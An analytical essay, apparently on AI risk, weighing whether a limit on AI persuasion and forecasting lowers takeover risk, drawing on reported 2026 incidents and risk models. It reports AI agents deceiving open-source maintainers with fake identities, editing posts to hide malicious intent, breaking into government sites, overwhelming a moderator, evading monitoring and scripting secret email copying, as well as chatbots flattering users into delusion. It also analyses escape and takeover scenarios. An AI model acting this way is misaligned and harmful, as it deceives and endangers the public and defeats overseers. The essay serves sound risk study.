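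In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but a maintainer must approve them. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented online identities to press one of them to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent other people messages and files to get them to run malicious code. One suspicious recipient opened the code in a secure environment, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

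One refusal is very little evidence about how persuasive AI is, since even a persuader who succeeds 95% of the time fails one time in twenty. The agent was also improvising during a hacking task, and AISI isn't sure the agent understood it was dealing with real people. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic later reviewed the case and found that Mythos 5 was very hard to dissuade from the attack, even after being told that the developers were real.

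Humans have succeeded with a similar approach. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux computers use. Someone calling himself Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the project for more than two years. Other accounts, probably invented, complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow and urged him to share control, which he eventually did. This took more patience than eloquence. Mythos 5's campaign lasted four days at most. An AI that kept up the same effort for two years, on hundreds of projects at once, would not have to be any more persuasive than Jia Tan. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

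### Wearing people down

OpenAI's agents beat another human gatekeeper without persuading him. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026), they made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits over three months to DseWiki, a small German site for programmers, and fought its moderator's attempts to remove them. That is between 160 and 200 edits a day, far more than one volunteer can deal with. The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs* gives a count of only 1,800 posts, so the true scale is uncertain.

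Companies and researchers disclosed many smaller incidents in the autumn. The table lists some of them. Its sources are the Associated Press, The Indian Express, Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), and Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, which covers the security company NewCore's test of xAI's Grok Bot.

| Target | What the agents did | Did it rely on deceiving a person? | Result |
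|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau website | Logged in without permission and collected data | No | Only data that was already public |
| US Department of Education website | Tried to get data from the civil rights office | No | Failed |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | Broke in | No | Reached non-sensitive data |
| Library and Archives Canada | Tried simple hacks; the link to OpenAI is unconfirmed | No | Apparently failed |
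| Philadelphia police website | Sent a false tip about an unsolved murder | Yes, in effect | The site marked it as spam |
| Epoch AI website | Probed the site and impersonated staff | Possibly | Reached no private data |
| NewCore employees' accounts | Tried 31 times in five days to open their apps | No | Failed |

Most of these attempts were crude, and several failed. None shows an AI unusually good at deceiving people. Some people also began to suspect AI with little reason. In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence had caused outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration. Investigators traced the outages to ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug.

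### Attachment and delusion

Chatbots have also influenced people unintentionally. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users liked the older model's warm manner, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Users kept campaigning under the slogan "keep4o", but OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when about one user in a thousand still chose it on a given day.

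When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, users campaigned to keep it, without the model having to argue for its own survival. A system with its own aims could benefit from the same loyalty if its developer wanted to shut it down, and it would need to be no more charming than a good friend. But the campaign delayed the retirement by only about six months, and it succeeded when the stakes were low, because OpenAI was simplifying its product range, not responding to an emergency.

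The delusion cases are more serious. In August 2025 the New York Times described a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that endangered the internet, and he wrote to government agencies to warn them. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether this was real, and each time it reassured him. The Times had earlier described a New York accountant whom ChatGPT encouraged to think he was living in a simulation. ChatGPT also advised him to stop taking prescribed medicines and to see less of his friends and family.

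Both men acted against their own interests, which is the condition that Kapoor and Narayanan stress. But the chatbot had no plan for either of them. It mostly agreed with ideas they were already exploring, for as many hours as they wanted. Cult recruiters and fraudsters have led people into beliefs at least as strange, so these cases are consistent with a persuasion ceiling. But many more people now have such a companion available at any hour. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate can't show how often chatbots cause delusions, because it had no comparison group and many of these people would have been ill anyway.

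An AI looking for any willing helper might find one among so many users, but an AI that needed a particular general to change sides couldn't count on him being susceptible. The recruiter's recovery also supports Buterin's idea of giving people their own AI to consult. The recruiter began to doubt his theory after he described it to Google's chatbot Gemini, which told him the chance of it being true was close to zero. Gemini could give a useful second opinion because it had not taken part in the earlier conversation.

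### Thousands of agents and a few suppliers

The large numbers of AI copies in the scenarios are becoming less hypothetical. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at one time on its most-used internal platform. This is about 15% of the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 that *AI 2027* describes for March 2027, though the comparison doesn't account for how much work each agent can do.

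People already need AI to find out what large numbers of agents have done. Anthropic scanned a large set of test transcripts for incidents like its own earlier ones, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as severe. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, and it describes its AI analysts as "often-unreliable". OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that it lost nothing important to its conclusions this way. The investigators had no access to the internal model that was mainly responsible. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, a few specialists at OpenBrain have to check Agent-4 with the help of an AI they can't fully trust.

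Governments depend on the same few companies for AI models and for much of their information about those models. AISI can test a model before release only if its developer provides it, and in September Anthropic withheld a model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In the United States, a presidential task force met in November to discuss how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks by AI. The administration had not announced any mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. This dependence gives influence to the people who run the companies. An AI would gain influence from it only if its company's managers couldn't tell its aims from their own.

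### Who stopped the agents

People did stop these systems. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August. OpenAI paused training again in September, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown unauthorised behaviour. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the company keeps using Agent-4 because a rival is close behind. OpenAI slowed down even though it also had close rivals and its agents had done nothing as sinister as what Agent-4 does.

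The September pause lasted less than a month. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company can sustain a short pause much more easily than an open-ended one, so these pauses are weak evidence of what it would do if a problem took years to fix.

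Detection was much slower than the response. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack, Fortune (2026) reported, and by then the attack was over. Many of the agents' runs had ended together on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't establish, so people may not have caused all of the decline in activity. OpenAI had also failed to act on warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Researchers at the firm Transluce, not OpenAI, first revealed the agents' activity on American government websites. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It had rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

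OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026), California sued the company in November, alleging that it had admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI rejects the allegations as California presents them. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) argues that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That may be true, but a separate review by METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every such weakness in its production safeguards, though the reviewers hadn't verified this.

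Monitoring sometimes catches a plan before it causes damage. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the July agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's computers. OpenAI has said the compromise of its systems continued after 13 July, but METR did not investigate those later events.

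The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and they did little to hide from people. A system trying to stay hidden might have made much better use of the week before OpenAI noticed. But it would also have had to give up some of what made the July group effective, because 70,000 messages on a shared board leave a long record for investigators.

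## How much the limit should change risk estimates

The incidents of 2026 are evidence about what AI agents can do, but nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe from them. Researchers mostly estimate that probability by asking people for their judgement, and the answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The most thorough study of why people disagree suggests that the dispute over persuasion and forecasting is not a main cause, so settling it would probably leave most of the difference in place.

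### Two groups that barely moved

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views in April and May 2023. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had earlier put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The organisers expected estimates above 10% from the 11 "concerned" researchers. The two groups argued for eight weeks on a forum and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

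Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, and half of those who lowered their estimate cited policymakers' reactions to AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's case well.

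This definition excludes most outcomes of a power grab, such as a dictatorship run with AI or a takeover that left a few million people alive. The groups were somewhat closer, but still far apart, on the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which they put at 1% and 32%.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. None of these questions was about persuasive skill. The table gives the most informative questions and those closest to persuasion or forecasting. Each figure is a group's median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

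| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of yes: sceptics | Chance of yes: concerned | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown? | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 23% |
| Do three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates? | 3% | 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32% |
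| Does the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Does an AI, acting on its own, change or heavily influence a democratic election? | 0.3% | 2% | 1% / 0.1% | 20% / 21% |
| Does a large model show that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period? | 5% | 15% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 18% / 21% |
| A question about AI's forecasting skill | 19% | 33% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 26% / 21% |

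The evaluators' question would do the most to bring the groups together, but it would only narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. By the same measure, the question about forecasting skill would remove less than 1% of the disagreement, and the election question would remove none.

The election question did matter to the sceptics, whose risk estimate would rise tenfold if the answer was yes. But an AI that interfered in an election on its own initiative would have shown more than persuasive skill. It would have an aim nobody gave it and the means to pursue that aim unsupervised, and it might have got its result by hacking. Oddly, the concerned group's median estimate was lower if the answer to the deception question was yes. On other questions, some people in that group reasoned that catching a dangerous ability early gives society time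 to respond.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the long-run disagreement to how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often it will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. A limit on persuasion matters mostly for the last of these and a little for the others, because a public that AI could not persuade would respond better. When sceptics argued that a dangerous AI would need robots, one concerned participant answered that people could act for it, perhaps "via bribery/blackmail". Bribery and blackmail were also recurring substitutes for persuasion in the removal test.

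The study is small and old, and it can't show how a question it didn't ask would have scored. Some participants might have changed their estimates a lot if they had learned that AI could out-persuade any human. But a limit could not have closed the gap between 20% and 0.12% by itself. That would take more than seven successive halvings, and it would be surprising if a limit on two skills justified more than one or two.

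### Where the two camps say they differ

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by three people who wrote *AI 2027* and the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop that July, where several of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

The statement defines strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until such systems exist, and both accept that if they arrived within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. The camps disagree about whether that will happen. Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because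 it has to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can be developed. The three *AI 2027* authors expect automated AI research to produce it, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

They also differ over safety once AI is that capable. All of them think that nobody has solved alignment and that today's AI should not control critical systems on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan trust other means of control to manage the danger, while *AI 2027* expects those means to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

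The statement doesn't mention persuasion or forecasting, and its definition of strong AGI helps explain why. A system can meet that definition without being more persuasive than the best humans. So the two people who proposed the limit agree that AI could transform the world without exceeding that limit, and they are reassured by the pace at which such AI would arrive. In their guide to their position, AI as Normal Technology, their argument about safety rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't look especially hard. The limit on persuasion supports that claim but isn't its main basis.

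### Can anyone put a number on this?

Kapoor and Narayanan would object to the rest of this section. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes such probabilities as speculation presented with false precision. They recognise two ways to ground a probability. One is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, and the other is to work from an exact model, as a poker player does with the deck. Neither is possible for AI catastrophe, so every estimate is a personal judgement, and these judgements differ by orders of magnitude. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, for example, the 22 participants' final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 55%.

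The AI Futures Project replies that this would rule out estimates people use all the time. Kapoor and Narayanan treat nuclear war as a risk people can sensibly estimate. But a quarter of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%, and two teams of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The group considers AI risk a harder case of the same kind.

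In its other example, from the beginning of March 2020, one school of thought extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 and expected a pandemic, while another pointed out that most alarming forecasts fail and that this one depended on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project claims that deep uncertainty is no reason to act as if one were certain of being safe, though it doesn't claim that alarm is usually right. A reader of AI Snake Oil, as Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter was then called, applied the point to their own conclusions, arguing that if the forecasts are that unreliable, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would raise the risk either.

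The pandemic is an imperfect parallel because forecasters in March 2020 had a growth curve to extend and a history of earlier pandemics, whereas there is no such curve for AI takeovers. Long arguments about unprecedented events also have a poor record in general. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* counts it against the concerned group that they failed to persuade people selected for predicting well. Another defends the group, saying that anyone who expects a break with precedent has to argue for it in several steps, while someone who expects continuity can point to the past.

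All this is a strong reason not to trust any single estimate of the risk, whether 0.12%, 5% or 20%. It is a much weaker reason to distrust estimates of how much a limit on persuasion would reduce the risk, because the proportional reduction, whether a tenth or four-fifths, doesn't depend on the starting level. The size of the reduction is also a matter of judgement, but that judgement can be checked against particular steps in particular scenarios.

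### The calculation

A comparison still needs a structure that shows where a limit on persuasion would change the risk estimate. The best-known one comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which divides the risk up to 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
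| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such AI | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
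| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. Carlsmith published that figure in 2021, and in May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10%. The numbers here illustrate how the steps combine, and readers can substitute their own.

A limit on persuasion and forecasting mainly affects the fifth step, the struggle between AI systems that want power and the people who could stop them. It hardly affects the first, because Carlsmith counts research, engineering and strategy as well as persuasion among the tasks that bring power, and a system needs to excel at only some of them. The second step depends on profit and rivalry. The third and fourth depend mostly on how training shapes an AI's goals, although an AI that could talk its developers out of their doubts would be a little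 more likely to reach the market.

Let *r* be the chance that a takeover succeeds if there is a limit, divided by the chance that it succeeds if there is none. An *r* of 1 means the limit makes no difference, and an *r* of 0 means it prevents every takeover. If *p* is the risk without a limit, the risk with one is *r* × *p*. Someone who is unsure and gives the limit a probability *c* should put the risk at

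*p* × (1 − *c* + *c* × *r*)

The table takes 5.1% as the value without a limit.

| *r* | Fifth step with a limit | Total risk with a limit | Risk if 20% sure of a limit | Risk if 80% sure | Fall from changing one's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 1.8% | 57% |

The last column shows how much the debate matters in practice. If *r* is 0.5, someone who moves from doubting the limit to mostly believing in it should cut their estimate by a third. If *r* is 0.9, the same change of mind lowers the estimate by 6%, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of Carlsmith's other steps. For instance, changing the third step from 40% to 30% would cut the total by a quarter.

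Carlsmith probably already gave some weight to a limit when he chose 40% for the fifth step. If so, the value without a limit is above 5.1%. For example, if he was 30% sure of a limit with an *r* of 0.5, the value would be 6.0% without a limit and 3.0% with one, and the ratio between them would still be 0.5.

*r* also depends on the kind of limit. AI already beats professional persuaders in text chats about policy, so any limit on changing ordinary opinions must be somewhat above human level. That limit would leave AI with a modest edge, and *r* would be closer to 1 than under the stricter assumption.

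### What *r* might be in each kind of scenario

The value of *r* depends on how a takeover works, so it is better to estimate it separately for each kind of scenario. The removal test gives a starting point. A step that needs only human skill leaves *r* at 1, while a step with a weaker substitute lowers *r* according to how much less often the substitute works.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the step hardest to achieve without superhuman persuasion was winning over a hostile public within a year. Suppose half of all successful takeovers of this type would depend on that step, while the rest would move too fast for public opinion to matter. If payments and growth would win the public over only five-eighths as often as superhuman persuasion, *r* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 5/8, or about 0.8. It would be about 0.6 if all such takeovers depended on winning over the public, and 1 if none did.

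We can make a similar estimate for the quiet takeover by a chief executive. If a limit means that an AI's subtle influence can multiply his odds of success by 10 instead of 100, *r* is about 0.2 if he started with a 1% chance and about 0.6 if he started with 10%.

The other ranges below are judgements based on the same kind of reasoning, with less arithmetic. A careful reader could set any of them 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower.

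| Kind of scenario | Plausible *r* | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A confined AI facing determined guards | 0.1–0.5 | It can do little except talk, unless it can hack its way out |
| AI takes over from inside a company, within months | 0.8–0.95 | Few people have to agree, and they already want to go ahead |
| AI takes over while building factories and weapons for years | 0.6–0.9 | It has to keep officials and the public cooperative for longer |
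| An AI escapes and exploits a crisis | 0.6–0.9 | Money and hacking replace charm, but it has to guess how society will react |
| Gradual loss of influence with no plot | 0.9–1 | Competition drives it |
| A military coup with machine forces | 0.85–1 | The soldiers need no persuading |
| An elected leader removes the checks on his power | 0.7–0.95 | Leaders have done this without AI, but he may have to win another election |
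| A private group builds its own forces | 0.5–0.8 | A cover story has to hold until the factories are finished |
| A chief executive rises through influence alone | 0.2–0.6 | Popularity and political favours do most of the work |

Carlsmith's estimate concerns AI systems that seek power for themselves, so only the first four rows apply to it. If such a takeover had a 5% chance of fitting the first row, 40% the second, 30% the third and 25% the fourth, the average *r* would be between about 0.65 and 0.9. That would lower Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate to between 3.3% and 4.6%, and his later estimate of 10% to between 6.5% and 9%. The confined AI has the lowest *r* in the table but barely affects the result, because companies no longer confine AI that way.

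Power grabs need a separate starting estimate, such as the 2% to 20% that members of the AI Futures Project give for a chief executive becoming dictator. If half of that risk came from influence, with an *r* of 0.4, and half from loyal machines and hidden access to weapons, with an *r* of 0.9, a limit would reduce it to between 1.3% and 13%. A limit would then protect more against this kind of plotter than against a misaligned AI, though a plotter who knew about it would presumably rely on machines and weapons instead.

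Averages like this can mislead. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates warns that when each link in a chain of conditional probabilities could be wrong by orders of magnitude, a few very dangerous possibilities can dominate the average. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. The same caution applies to *r*. Someone who thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9 gets an average of 0.55 and a risk of 2.8%, but they believe the risk is either 1.0% or 4.6%, and finding out which would be very useful.

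### A sign of other limits

So far *r* has accounted only for what AI loses when it can't persuade or forecast better than people. But learning of this limit might also change our estimates of what else AI can do. If more intelligence soon stops helping in politics, perhaps it also soon stops helping in military strategy, running a company or choosing experiments.

Suppose there is some chance of a broad limit, meaning that AI stays near human level at strategy, research and weapons design, and that such a limit would cut a takeover's chance of success to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Someone might put the chance of a broad limit at 10% if AI persuasion turns out to have no ceiling and 40% if it has one. With an *r* of 0.8 for the direct effect, discovering a ceiling should lower their estimate of a takeover's chance of success to about 0.6 of what it would be without one. The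 indirect effect, which comes from the higher chance of a broad limit, is then about as large as the direct one.

Whether 40% is reasonable depends on why the limit exists. Chance and limited data may hold back forecasting, but they matter much less when an AI looks for a software flaw, which either exists or doesn't. Chip designs and proteins can also be tested. Strategy is the skill most likely to share the limit, because a strategist has to predict what people will do. Events in 2026 also suggest that these skills can advance separately, since AI had only matched, not surpassed, the best forecasters when swarms of agents were already breaking into companies.

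People's estimates tend to move together, partly because they hold a whole picture of AI rather than a list of separate claims. In their guide, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the two positions as worldviews whose parts support one another, and say that if they are mistaken it is "more likely that we will be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". A reader who came to share their whole view would lower their estimates for several of Carlsmith's steps at once. The limit on persuasion would not explain all of that drop, so the reader should not reverse all of it after reading an experiment in which AI persuaded somebody.

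### A delay instead of a defence

In some scenarios a limit would make a takeover slower without making it impossible. Delay helps only if something happens in the extra time.

Suppose a takeover needs one year with superhuman persuasion and three years without it, and that each year people have a 20% chance of discovering the plot and stopping it. The plot survives 80% of the time in the fast case and 51% in the slow one, so *r* is 0.64. If the yearly chance of discovery is only 5%, the plot survives 95% and 86% of the time, and *r* is 0.9. Almost all of the delay's value therefore depends on people watching for the plot. OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, which does not suggest that people would have a high chance of discovering an AI that was trying to hide.

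A limit also reduces risk by a smaller proportion if AI systems can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time without a limit and 20% with one, *r* is 0.5 for a single attempt. After three independent attempts, the chances of at least one success are 78% and 49%, and *r* is 0.62. After ten, *r* is 0.9. Real attempts would not be independent, because a public failure would put people on guard, which could lower the chances of every later attempt. But a failure could also go unnoticed or look like an ordinary security incident.

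Estimates with a deadline hide this, because a catastrophe delayed past the deadline counts as one that never happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics put the chance of any of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, halving of the population and a collapse in well-being, at 7.6% before 2100. Over the next thousand years they put it at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. A good part of the apparent disagreement about whether something terrible will happen is about when it will.

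A delay of four centuries would be valuable, and so would one of four years if people used it well. The joint statement lists what both camps want done in the meantime, including alignment research, outside audits, whistleblower protection and governments that understand what the companies are building. Three of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023 did so because policymakers had begun to pay attention, so at least some worried people think time gives society a chance to adapt. But a delay also gives more companies and states time to build their own systems, and some of these developers may be less careful.

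### What defenders would lose

A ceiling on AI persuasion and forecasting would limit defenders as well as attackers. If no AI can do either much better than people, that includes the systems a government might use to detect a plot, convince a divided legislature to act or decide which of many possible dangers to spend money on. *Asterisk*'s joint statement includes the hope that defenders who use AI widely will become more resilient, but a ceiling would make that less likely.

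A limit on superhuman persuasion and forecasting would also constrain defenders, which pushes *r* upwards. Suppose these skills would raise an attacker's chance of success by a quarter and, in defenders' hands, cut it by a tenth. Together they multiply the chance by 1.125, so removing both gives an *r* of 0.89, compared with 0.8 if only the attacker lost them. If the defenders' skills would instead cut the chance by a third, *r* is 1.2, and the limit makes the attacker more likely to succeed.

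Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether the defenders have a capable AI on their side, which Buterin and Kokotajlo disagreed about. If they don't, they lose nothing from a ceiling on persuasion, because they never had the advantage it would remove. *r* is close to the values in the table where only one company has the best AI and that AI's loyalty is in doubt. It should be higher where several rivals have comparable systems and use them to check one another.

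The attacker's task probably depends more on persuasive skill than the defender's in one respect, because an attacker sometimes has to talk people out of protecting themselves, while a defender asks them to act in their own interest. But the study by Rosenberg and colleagues was also a small test of how well humans can raise an alarm, and the result was poor. Well-informed people who believed AI had a one in four chance of destroying civilisation spent eight weeks trying to explain this to intelligent, patient listeners, and the median listener's estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

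Better persuasion by the worried side would have helped the sceptics only if that side was right, and would otherwise have misled them. The sceptics' answers suggest that evidence would have moved them more than eloquence. The most informative question for them was whether other superforecasters would come to see AI as dangerous, and they gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory. An AI forecaster with a long public record of being right might persuade such people when an articulate expert can't. But a ceiling on forecasting accuracy would make it much harder for an AI to build a record that stands out from the best humans'.
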